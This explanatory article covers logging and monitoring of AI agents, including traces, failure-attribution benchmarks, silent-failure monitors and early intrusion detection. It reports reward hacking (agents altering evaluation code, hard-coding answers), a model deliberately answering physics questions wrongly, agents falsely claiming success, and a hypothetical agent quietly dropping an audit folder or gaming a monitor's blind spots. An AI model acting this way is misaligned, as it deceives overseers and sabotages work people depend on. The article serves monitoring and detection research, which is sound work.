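# Agent logging and monitoring for debugging and for detecting misalignment

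## What do agent logs record, and what question are they asked?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. The code around the model, called a scaffold, passes it the task, carries out the tool calls it requests and returns the results. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the loop's length as anywhere from a handful of calls to thousands of steps.

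Developers keep records of these runs mainly because agents fail in ways that ordinary software does not. A broken program usually stops with an error message, but an agent may call the same tool over and over or finish with a plausible answer that is slightly wrong. Writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) in August 2026, engineers who run agents in production say they use their records to find out why a task cost far more than usual, why the agent repeated a call, and whether it did what it said it did. An agent can give a false account of its work by mistake or because it was working against the person who set the task, and the same records are the main evidence in both cases.

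### The contents of a trace

Observability means collecting and linking logs, traces and metrics so that people can reconstruct what a system did and why. For agents, the central record is the trace, a tree of steps. Each step is recorded as a span, with an identifier, a kind, a start time, a duration and a status. *Inside the LLM Call*, a walkthrough from OpenTelemetry, the open-source project that standardises such records, shows the tree for a coding assistant. The top span covers the whole agent run, and below it are separate spans for each model call and each tool call. When an agent delegates work to another agent, the second agent's spans appear below the point of delegation.

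*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports tens to a few hundred spans for a typical run, and 64 for a representative run of one database agent. Its traces also contain spans for memory operations, messages between agents and the decisions of guardrails, the filters that check what an agent takes in or does. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) adds labels for the phase of work and the responsible agent, so a reader can follow a task from the agent that planned it to the agent that wrote the code.

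OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists fields for each model call, including the provider and the requested model. The notes to OpenTelemetry's Python package (OpenTelemetry, 2026) add the model that responded, the number of input and output tokens, the reason the model stopped, and settings such as temperature. For a tool call, the conventions specify the tool's name and type, an identifier for the call, and the class of any error. Several widely used coding agents, including VS Code Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code, can export telemetry through OpenTelemetry.

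OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still unfinished. In June 2026 the project moved them from its core specification to a separate repository and replaced the old text with a *Moved* notice. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository still has the status "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August 2026. Field names may therefore change, and two products that both claim to support the conventions may not record the same things.

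### What the record often leaves out

A trajectory is the complete, ordered record of one run: inputs, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final output. A trace can hold a whole trajectory, but it often holds only an outline. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* listed tool call arguments, tool results, chat history, model output and system instructions as "Opt-In" fields. The Python package still leaves message content out unless a developer changes a setting.

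This default makes sense because prompts and outputs are large, expensive to store, and often contain private data that an on-call engineer has no business reading. OpenTelemetry lets developers record no content, record it on the spans, or store it separately with its own access controls and put only a reference on the span. *Observability and Fault Injection* describes a more limited compromise, in which a span may carry a short preview of the arguments or a hash, a fingerprint computed from the text. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a given text matches the one the agent used, but no one can recover the text from the hash.

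Logs may also lack the model's reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before or between their actions, but Dubois, Zorer and colleagues point out in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) that whether it reaches the log depends on the model and the set-up. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning. Some research designs, such as *AgentTrace* (2026), give the agent's deliberations their own entries by separating cognitive, operational and contextual records.

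A tool-call span may show that the agent ran a script without showing which files the script opened or which servers it contacted. According to Dubois and colleagues, logs only sometimes include file operations and network requests inside the agent's sandbox. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a way to collect this data from outside the agent. The method uses eBPF, which runs small checked programs inside the operating system's kernel, to read the agent's encrypted traffic with the model and to monitor the system calls that follow. An investigator can then compare the messages between the agent and the model with what happened on the host.

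Different readers need different parts of these records. Operators watch dashboards for slow or expensive runs, and developers open single traces to find a fault. AWS's *Observability and monitoring for agentic systems* adds compliance staff and forensic investigators to the list. It also warns of two common gaps. Some organisations measure their servers but don't record the agent's steps, and others lose the links between spans when one agent hands work to another, leaving fragments that can't be reassembled.

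### A backup script with one folder missing

An invented case shows how far such a record goes. A company's nightly backup has stopped because someone moved the data from `/data` to `/srv`. An operator pastes the error message into a task and asks an agent to repair the script. The log, with full content switched on, looks like this:

| Step | Operation | Arguments | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
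| 1 | read file | `backup.sh` | Script copies `/data/*`; an old comment names the folders accounts, mail and orders |
| 2 | run command | `ls /srv` | accounts, audit, mail, orders |
| 3 | edit file | replace `/data/*` with `/srv/accounts /srv/mail /srv/orders` | saved |
| 4 | run command | `./backup.sh` | finished without error |
| 5 | run command | `./check_backup.sh` | archive opens, no damaged files, PASS |
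| 6 | final answer | | The backup runs again and the check passes |

The new script skips the `audit` folder. The check still passes because it tests the files inside the archive without comparing them with the folders on the disk. OpenTelemetry's default settings would leave the two right-hand columns empty, so a reader would see a file read, an edit and three commands, all successful, and couldn't tell that a folder was missing. If the log included full content, a reader could find the omission by comparing step 2 with step 3.

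It is harder to tell why the agent left out `audit`. It may have copied the three names from the old comment and overlooked the fourth folder, `audit`, in the listing. Or it may have left the folder out on purpose, because `audit` holds the company's record of who changed what, and losing the disk later would then destroy that record for good. Both explanations fit all six rows, including the final answer, which is true either way. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about tests of real models, where an agent that reasons about deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same outcome as one that never considered deceiving them.

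The next place to look is the chain of thought from just before step 3, if the log contains it. It may mention the comment, or a wish to keep the audit records out of the archive. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches each kind of information to the causes it can help establish. Within an activity log, only the reasoning, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps bear on what the paper calls cognitive errors, which are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The paper adds that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. An explicit plan to drop the folder would be strong evidence that the agent did so deliberately, while an innocent-looking chain of thought would be weaker evidence of a slip.

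An investigator can also rerun the task with the details changed. Suppose the old comment is edited to name `accounts`, `audit` and `mail`. An agent that copies the comment will drop `orders`, whereas an agent whose goal is to delete the audit records will still drop `audit`. This test requires the exact model version, settings, scaffold and complete inputs, which Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep available. Rerunning the task unchanged provides weaker evidence, because models repeat honest mistakes too. For example, some models reliably solve a task posed in English but fail the same task in another language.

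Concealment would show up in the log as an action that the repair did not need, such as deleting a line that warns about skipped folders or editing the check. A false statement is weaker evidence of concealment, because an agent that had overlooked `audit` might report in good faith that every folder was safe.

All of this evidence can be deleted before anyone needs it. The company may not notice the missing folder until it tries to restore it months later. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic at the time stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange to have nothing stored.

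### Error, reward hacking and sabotage

These three differ in what the agent pursues. In an honest error, the agent pursues the task it was given and gets it wrong. In reward hacking, it gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In sabotage, it deliberately harms the work or systems in its care and usually conceals this. Reward hacking and sabotage are both forms of misalignment, in which an agent pursues something other than what its developer or user intended.

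The backup log is also consistent with reward hacking. Suppose `audit` contains an old file that the check always rejects as damaged. Leaving the folder out is then the quickest way to a PASS, and the agent could do it for that reason alone. Kirgis and colleagues collect real cases of reward hacking from published evaluations. Agents have altered evaluation code so that it always reports success, returned hard-coded answers, and copied a bug fix from a project's later history. In an opposite case from the same collection, OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that scoring too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, and that it should answer incorrectly on purpose. An evaluator who saw only the score would have concluded that the model was weak at physics.

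An investigator cannot tell which of the three has occurred from the size of the damage. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer whose unintended changes left the machine unusable, and nothing in their account suggests malice. A careful saboteur might do far less visible harm. Existing incident categories do not always separate the three either. Ezell and colleagues count as "cognitive errors" both doing the assigned task badly and doing an undesirable task instead, such as manipulating a user into a purchase. This broad category is reasonable for their purpose, which is to generate hypotheses without assuming a human-like mind, but an investigator who files the backup case under it still has to decide between the slip and the deliberate omission.

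### From record to response

A log has no effect until somebody acts on it. Between the run and any consequence lie five stages:

1. Record: software stores the run, in whatever detail its settings allow.
2. Select: a rule, a random draw or a program picks the runs that deserve review.
3. Judge: a person or a monitor reads a selected run and decides what happened.
4. Escalate: whoever made the finding passes it to someone with the authority to act.
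5. Respond: that person stops the agent, repairs the damage, narrows its permissions or changes the system.

A monitor is a program, often a language model, that reads trajectories and flags some of them. It can work while the agent is still running, which may allow a response before the harm occurs, or it can read stored logs afterwards. A monitor that reads every run selects runs and makes a first judgement of them in the same step.

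Debugging and sabotage detection can use the same five stages, but they start from different questions. A developer who is debugging already has a failed or suspicious run and asks why it failed. Engineers writing for CNCF use software to flag runs with loops, high cost or tool errors, which are good signs that an agent is having trouble, and people then review those runs. Someone looking for sabotage asks whether a run that looks good really is. The backup run cost little and had no loops or errors, so under those rules nobody would review it, and the accuracy of the debugging tools used next would not matter. Dubois and colleagues recommend also reviewing successes that took suspiciously few steps, since a very short run may mean that the agent found a shortcut, but the backup run's six steps would probably not stand out for a small repair.

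Recorded behavior can also be missed when the logs are judged. Dubois and colleagues collected 1,247 transcripts of agents attempting security puzzles to find out how often the agents had refused to continue. They first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", which turned up a few refusals. When they read the transcripts, they found clear refusals that used none of the search words.

Recall, the share of real cases that a monitor flags, measures that kind of loss. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged runs that are real cases. When real cases are rare, a monitor can have high recall and a low false-positive rate but still have low precision. If 10 of 10,000 runs are sabotage, and a monitor flags 8 of them along with 100 of the 9,990 harmless runs, its recall is 80 per cent and its false-positive rate is about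 1 per cent. Its precision is 8 out of 108, or roughly 7 per cent, so a reviewer will open 13 or 14 flagged runs for each real case. If only one run in 10,000 were sabotage, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision below 1 per cent.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that safety monitoring should accept some of this extra reading. A handful of confirmed incidents may be enough for an investigator, and when the event is as rare and obvious as a deleted database, a person can check each flag by hand. They would therefore design the search to miss as few cases as possible. The argument is weaker for the backup script, because a reviewer who has the full log might still be unable to tell what the agent was trying to do.

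Recall is also the hardest of the three to measure. Reviewers can calculate precision from the flagged runs alone, provided they judge those runs correctly. To calculate recall, they also need to know how many real cases the monitor missed, and that number is unknown in ordinary traffic. Evaluators therefore have to plant known cases among harmless runs and count how many the monitor flags.

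## How well do debugging tools find the fault in a failed run?

To measure recall, evaluators need runs whose faults are already known. Debugging researchers collect failed runs, have experts mark the step where each one went wrong, and count how often a tool picks the same step. They call the task of finding the agent and step that caused a run to fail "failure attribution". The tool has to name the agent because most of the test runs come from teams of agents, such as a planner, a web browser and a coder, that pass work to one another.

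### The earliest decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition. Take a trajectory $\tau$ with steps 1 to $n$, and write $Z(\tau)=1$ if the run failed and $Z(\tau)=0$ if it succeeded. Now replace the action at step $t$ with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps follow correctly from the change. Call the result $\tau^{(t)}$. Step $t$ is a decisive error if this repair turns the failure into a success, and the tool has to find the earliest such step:

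$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}$$

A tool's step accuracy is the share of runs in which the step it picks, $\hat{t}$, equals $t^*$. Its agent accuracy is the share in which it picks the agent that acted at $t^*$. Agent accuracy is usually much higher, because one agent may act many times in a run, so a tool can pick the right agent but the wrong step.

In the backup example, where the agent left out the `audit` folder, the decisive error is the edit at step 3. Copying all four folders at that step would have produced a complete backup. A better check at step 5 could also have fixed the run, but step 3 comes first. The label would be the same whether the agent overlooked the folder or dropped it on purpose, because the definition covers only an action's effect.

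### Three ways to ask a model, May 2025

Zhang and colleagues built a test set called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 agent systems. For each of 126 runs, a program called CaptainAgent automatically assembled a team to answer one question. These "algorithm-generated" runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs, the "hand-crafted" ones, come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people designed, and some run to 130 steps. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the runs, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels.

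The paper compares three ways of prompting a language model to find the error:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it judges to be a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the choice on that half until one step is left.

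With GPT-4o as the reader and the correct answer to each question supplied, the scores in per cent were:

| Method | Agent accuracy, generated | Agent accuracy, hand-crafted | Step accuracy, generated | Step accuracy, hand-crafted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 29.10 | 12.00 | 19.06 | 4.16 |
| All at once | 54.33 | 55.17 | 12.50 | 5.26 |
| Step by step | 35.20 | 34.48 | 25.51 | 7.02 |
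| Binary search | 44.13 | 51.72 | 23.98 | 6.90 |

A tool that reads the whole log at once can compare the agents but loses track of individual steps. Reading step by step makes individual steps easier to track but agents harder to compare, and it used about five times as many tokens on the hand-crafted runs. The abstract's figure of 53.5 per cent agent accuracy is the average for reading all at once, and its figure of 14.2 per cent step accuracy is the average for reading step by step. Later papers often quote the two figures as if one tool had achieved both.

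Those averages include a second round of tests without the correct answers. In that round, all three methods scored between 13.5 and 16.6 per cent for step accuracy on the generated runs, which is worse than guessing. On the longest hand-crafted logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero with every method.

The methods were still of some use to a developer. Given the whole log at once, GPT-4o placed the error within five steps of the labelled one in 43 per cent of the hand-crafted runs. Across all these runs, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure, so a developer would have known which agent to work on first. A tool that is right only on average is much less useful to someone who needs to know what happened in one particular run.

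### Why the origin is hard to find

An error often looks worse later than it does when the agent makes it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and then fails in its attempts to recover. A tool that scores each step separately will tend to pick one of the failed recoveries rather than step 12, because the trouble is easier to see there.

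Their method, SOAP, corrects for this in two stages. First it gives each step an error score based on how a language model represents that step internally. Then it uses the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each piece of text draws on earlier text, to pass the scores of later steps back to the steps they depended on. With Qwen3.5-9B as the model, the second stage raised step accuracy on the generated runs of Who&When from 39.15 to 47.62 per cent. However, the second stage needs visible problems in later steps, and the backup run had none.

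Missing information also makes the fault harder to find. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the dataset's 184 runs and judged that in at least 21 per cent, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone. They then built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with full inputs, outputs, tool logs and system configuration, plus the software needed to rerun each one. The runs come from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs code.

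The best tool for reading these stored traces was an agent built on the open-source program mini-SWE-agent, which looks up parts of a trace as it needs them. Given the full trace and the task's correct answer, it reached 65.9 per cent agent accuracy and 30.3 per cent step accuracy. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and metadata, these fell to about 54 and 17 per cent. Full traces therefore raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, and the benefit of "up to 76%" in the paper's abstract is a relative figure. Step accuracy rose to 33.3 per cent when the tool could rerun the system from a suspected step to see whether a change there altered the outcome.

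By default, OpenTelemetry records neither inputs nor outputs. A tool reading a trace recorded this way would have less information than in any condition Chen and colleagues tested.

### When several steps share the blame

Chen and colleagues also changed the rule for assigning blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the invention is the decisive error if correcting it would have saved the run. In TraceElephant, the decisive error is the failed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. Both rules are sensible, since a developer may want to fix either agent. But the same answer from a tool could be right under one rule and wrong under the other.

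Experts disagree about which steps caused a failure, even when they follow the same instructions. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three annotators independently reviewed 289 logs, marking every step they thought had helped cause the failure and saying what the agent should have done instead. They disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. In one example, an analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first blames an early decision to write code. Another considers writing code a reasonable start and blames a later step. The resulting benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps all these answers and ranks steps by how many annotators marked them.

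In and colleagues also argue that language models were never as bad at this task as Who&When suggested, and that the single label per run had made sensible answers look wrong. When they sampled a model several times, its answers covered much of the range of the experts' answers. The point about labels is sound, but the labels can't account for all of the early results. TraceElephant's scores rose when the tool was given more of the trace, though the labels stayed the same. Newer models also do far better than GPT-4o on the original Who&When labels, so part of the weakness must have been in the models. A test that accepts several steps as correct is also easier to pass by luck, so its scores can't be compared directly with exact-step accuracy.

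### Scores in October 2026

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted current commercial models directly on Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on the generated runs, at 52.38 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs, at 39.29 per cent, whereas GPT-4o had scored less than 10 per cent. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent at fault, with 66.67 per cent on the generated runs and 82.14 per cent on the hand-crafted ones.

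The samples are small. The percentages are consistent with 63 generated and 28 hand-crafted runs, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs (39.29 against 35.71 per cent) is a single run. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't rise consistently with model size. That holds among the small open models they tested (0.5 to 7 billion parameters), but it fits the full table poorly, because on the hand-crafted runs the commercial models score between 25 and 39 per cent and the best small model scores 11.

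The same paper tests whether models have information about the error that they fail to report, using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. With the best prompting style, Qwen 7B reached 14.29 per cent step accuracy on the generated runs, while a probe on its activations reached 47.62 per cent. Zheng and colleagues call this a gap between what the model knows and what it says. Some of the gap may arise because the probe learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had none, so the probe could have picked up regularities in how Who&When's errors look.

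In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also use a model's internal activations, and train a second network to rank the steps of a run. For the Who&When and TraceElephant benchmarks, they trained it on a separate collection of 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. For AFTraj-2K and Who&When Pro, they trained it on one part of each benchmark and tested it on another.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches for the faulty step without using a language model. It counts the words and short character strings in each step, then learns from labelled runs which counts distinguish the faulty step from its neighbours.

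| Test set | Method and model | Step accuracy (%) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, generated | Direct prompting, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.38 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, generated | SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.62 | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| Who&When, generated | ReCast, Qwen3.5-27B | 45.43 | Jin and colleagues |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | Direct prompting, Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.29 | Zheng and colleagues |
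| Who&When, hand-crafted | SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 34.48 | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | ReCast, Qwen3.5-27B | 33.33 | Jin and colleagues |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | SOAP, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 42.64 | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | ReCast, Qwen3.5-27B | 35.69 | Jin and colleagues |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | SOAP, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 30.43 | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
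| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | ReCast, Qwen3.5-27B | 27.04 | Jin and colleagues |
| TraceElephant, all systems | RecordRoute, word and character counts | 27.06 | Duan and colleagues |
| AFTraj-2K | ReCast, Qwen3.5-27B | 84.05 | Jin and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro | ReCast, Qwen3.5-27B | 91.42 | Jin and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro | RecordRoute, word and character counts | 90.86 | Duan and colleagues |

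Differences of a few points between rows of the table mean little, because the studies ran their tests differently. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on half of each set and discarded the inputs that TraceElephant provides, whereas Jin and colleagues tested on nearly all of Who&When. But the gap between roughly 30 to 50 per cent on the older benchmarks and 90 per cent on Who&When Pro is much too large for these differences in method to explain.

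### Planted errors and natural ones

Who&When Pro contains thousands of runs with deliberately inserted errors, so each run can be labelled with certainty and little effort. TraceElephant contains failures that agents produced on their own. Even though Duan and colleagues trained RecordRoute separately for each benchmark, it found the exact step where the error occurred in 90.86 per cent of cases in Who&When Pro and only 27.06 per cent in TraceElephant.

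The two sets differ in more than the origin of their errors. Runs average about 6 candidate steps in Who&When Pro and about 27 in TraceElephant, so a guess is far more likely to be right in the first. RecordRoute also had thousands of planted errors to learn from and fewer than 200 natural ones. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the generated runs of Who&When average only 9 steps and are still much harder than those of Who&When Pro. Jin and colleagues prompted GPT-5.6 Luna step by step, without any training, and it got 31.99 per cent right on the generated runs and 63.58 per cent on Who&When Pro. A program that only compares wording can find nine in ten of the planted errors, so the inserted steps probably read differently from the text around them. A tool can learn to spot that difference without learning much about how agents fail.

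Faults are still harder to find in long runs. The 1,140 failed runs in LongRCA average 156 steps. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows handoffs and repeated content back through the log, so that the model reads only the steps that fed into the result. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on Who&When and LongRCA, the method beat the most accurate earlier one by 1.84 to 3.26 per cent in exact-step accuracy. It reduced token use by 66 to 90 per cent. For a company that wants to examine many runs, the lower cost may matter more than the small improvement in accuracy.

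All these scores are averages over runs that nobody picked to defeat the tool, and an agent trying to hide its behavior could seek out the cases where the tool does worst.

### A monitor for failures that nobody noticed

Attribution tools are used after somebody has noticed a failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), by the independent researcher Wei Wu, covers eight weeks of "silent" failures in an agent system that Wu runs to write regular digests and analyses. A failure was silent if its error signal never reached a person in a usable form. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new incidents, though they stopped 87 per cent of incidents from recurring. A person noticed about 70 per cent of the failures by reading the system's output as a user would and thinking that something looked wrong.

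*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) reports an attempt to automate the user's reading of a system's output. The monitor is meant to catch internal errors that the system has turned into fluent, believable text. In one such incident, the system captured an error page and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that did not exist. Five fixed rules first search the text for signs taken from past incidents, such as error codes inside an article or the same filler sentence repeated three times. If a rule finds a match, a language model reads the text and gives a verdict, which must quote its evidence word for word. The program discards any quotation that it can't find in the text.

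Wu labelled 24 past incidents and found that 16 were outside the monitor's scope because they involved no misleading text for it to read. In these cases, a process had died, the operating system had blocked an action, or someone had forgotten to deploy a component. Of the other eight incidents, three were fully within the monitor's scope and five were partly within it.

From the incidents within reach, Wu built a small test set:

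| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Known patterns caught | 6 of 6 |
| Sound texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 4 |
| Held-out patterns caught | 0 of 4 |

Wu wrote the rules from the six known patterns, so the perfect score on those patterns shows that the rules work as written but doesn't show how many future failures they will catch. The four held-out cases were false texts that no rule covered, such as an invented conference acceptance. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, since a tool that caught half of all new patterns would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. But there is also reason to expect misses because of how the tool is designed. The offline test used only the fixed rules, and in normal operation the language model reads a text only after a rule has fired, so it would never have seen the four held-out cases.

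The paper describes the rules as "sabotage-validated", meaning that Wu switched off one detector at a time and confirmed that the incident it guarded against then went undetected. Wu ran these tests because 67 checks in the same system had once been found to have been executing empty strings for months. The tests show that each detector is needed to catch its incident. They involved no sabotage by an agent, so they don't show whether the monitor would catch an agent trying to deceive it.

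The monitor then ran on live output. Its first run wrongly flagged a repeated star rating in about ten sources, and Wu corrected that rule the same day. It flagged nothing in a 26-day trial in which its verdicts had no effect. It also gave no verdicts in the 12 observed days of the next phase, when a verdict could lower quality scores and alert a person. Following rules of analysis fixed in advance, Wu correctly reports precision as undefined rather than claiming "no false alarms", because there were no flagged cases to divide by.

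Two faults found after the study period make the monitor's lack of verdicts look less reassuring. On 18 August, a person reading a routine nightly report noticed that the system had invented a grade of source reliability and had given a social-media source a higher grade than it deserved. The monitor was meant to find faults of this kind, but none of its five rules could detect them. Wu added a sixth rule the same day. By 5 October, the monitor had logged 56 more days without a verdict.

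The monitor also had ten silent failures by the end of the study. It once reported that an intact document had been cut off, when it had only reached the end of its sample. For about two months, its test suite wrote invented failures into the live record of scores. On the day Wu let its verdicts affect scores, it reported that they counted, but the scores did not change. The monitor's ordinary operation exposed none of the ten failures. People found them by auditing the code, checking the data before relying on it, and reading the monitor's reports with suspicion.

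All this evidence comes from one author's system, described in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Wu judged the incidents with Claude, which also helped build the monitor and drafted the paper, and no independent annotator checked the labels. Wu notes that fixes made after the earlier incidents may have left fewer faults for the monitor to catch. The counts don't establish rates for other systems.

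### Starting from a known failure

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) divides the analysis of a run into three questions: whether the agent failed, why, and when the failure became inevitable. In attribution benchmarks, the first question is already answered. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, for example, note that every trajectory in their data is known to have failed. The tool only has to choose which step was at fault, and blaming some step is always correct. The accuracies in the table above therefore come with no false-positive rate, which would measure how often the same tools blame a step in a run where nothing went wrong.

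It is often hard to tell that a run has failed, because an agent can fail without raising any error (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks on security-related coding tasks and confirms 170 silent failures, in which the code passed its tests but was insecure. A developer who diagnoses only the runs that fail their tests would miss these failures.

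Detection can work better when the monitor has something to compare the output with. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with outside services that return a well-formed answer containing a wrong number. A language model that saw the results of a consistency check flagged 82.4 per cent of the faulty runs and 13.9 per cent of the clean ones. If one run in a hundred were faulty, only about one flag in 18 would be correct. The agent still reported the suspect number in 77.4 per cent of the flagged runs.

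Without such a check, people usually have a language model read the trajectory and decide whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests this approach on tasks where the state of a database shows what happened. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, agents that explicitly announce when they have finished falsely claimed success in 75.8 per cent of their failures. The judging models tended to treat confident wording, or a long and complicated series of actions, as evidence that the work was done.

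## Why can tools built for accidents miss deliberate sabotage?

A deceptive agent could exploit a judging model's bias toward confident wording. Computer security specialists have studied the difference between accidental and deliberate failure since at least 1980. Like agent developers today, they started with large stores of records collected for another purpose.

### Records kept for billing

James Anderson's *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) advised an organisation on how to improve its monitoring for computer misuse. The organisation's accounting programs collected data on every machine's use each day, and it kept several years of this data on tape and drew its audit reports from it. Anderson judged that audit trails at computer installations in general were "rarely complete and almost never geared to the needs of the security officers".

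Some systems recorded how many pages of data had moved between the files and the processor, but not whether the user was reading or writing. That was enough for billing, but a security officer needs more detail because a user who reads or writes a program as though it were data is, in Anderson's view, almost certainly trying to get round the system's controls. Most systems also discarded failed attempts to log on, since storing them took too many resources. Keeping them was also risky, because a legitimate user's typing error can put most of a real password into the log. OpenTelemetry's designers faced a similar choice when they left out prompts and outputs by default.

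The 1980 report defines accidents and deliberate acts separately. A "risk" is an accidental exposure of information, or a breakdown caused by faulty hardware or software. A "threat" is the possibility of a deliberate, unauthorised attempt to reach information, alter it, or make a system unreliable. Anderson then describes three sorts of insider, in order of how hard it is to find them in an audit trail:

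- A masquerader works under someone else's name and password. This activity comes on top of the real owner's, so it should show up as work at odd hours or in unusual amounts.
- A legitimate user misuses access that comes with the job. There may be no extra activity at all, and Anderson thought that no method would detect small misuse, such as extracting two more records than the work required.
- A clandestine user has control of the machine itself and can work below the level at which it writes the records.

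An AI agent is most like the legitimate user, because its developer gives it credentials and a harmful edit requires the same permission as a good one. In the backup example, the agent had permission to change the script, and it left out the `audit` folder without accessing a forbidden file or running an extra command.

Anderson's way of finding misuse was to learn what was normal for each user. A program kept a history of sessions, including their length, the volume of input and output, and the files they touched. It reported any session in which one of these measures lay more than 2.58 standard deviations from the average. (Anderson describes this as the five per cent range, but for normally distributed values it is about one per cent.) For the times at which people logged on, the report suggests a simple score, which adds up the squared differences between two days' counts for each hour:

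$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{24} (A_i - B_i)^2$$

Five sample users scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41, so a security officer would probably have looked into the users with 107 and 41. Those two had the least regular habits, but nothing suggested that either had done anything wrong.

The report describes two cases where this approach stops working. If someone normally logs on at any hour, no hour is abnormal. A new user has no history, so the trial program could only compare that person's sessions with fixed limits that applied to everyone. Both problems are worse for AI agents. A coding agent may repair a database in one run and write tests in the next, so its range of normal behavior is very wide, and each new model has no history.

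Dorothy Denning generalized the approach in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her design keeps statistical profiles of how people use files and programs, and looks for new audit records that depart from them. It relies on the hypothesis that security violations produce abnormal patterns of use, which is reasonable when someone logs in with a stolen password but much weaker when an insider's harmful work looks like the rest of their job.

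Neither author thought ordinary records were useless for security. Anderson wanted to add to the accounting data, ideally with independent trails for each major part of the machine, and accepted that this would mean more work for whoever read them. *A Model of Security Monitoring* (Bishop, 1989) separates logging (recording information) from auditing (analysing it), and applies the same model to security mechanisms and backups. An organisation can therefore use one set of records for two purposes but may need to analyse them differently for each.

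### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

A reliable program has to work despite random errors and mistakes. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, calls the machine it runs on "Murphy's computer", after the saying that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. The name is a counterpart to "Satan's computer", a phrase from the mid-1990s. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Ross Anderson (not the James Anderson of the 1980 report) and Needham consider a network controlled by an opponent who can alter messages at will. Such a network may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

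In one of their cases, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep working overnight, while its main computers were busy. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card so that a cash machine could check it without contacting the main computers. But the design didn't link the PIN to the account number on the card, and criminals who noticed this took money from other people's accounts.

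That design would probably have passed tests for accidents. Engineers could have tried scratched cards, wrong PINs and broken connections, and the machines might have handled them all properly. A scratch would expose the flaw only if it turned one valid account number into another and left the PIN intact. That would almost never happen by chance, but the criminals could make the same change whenever they liked.

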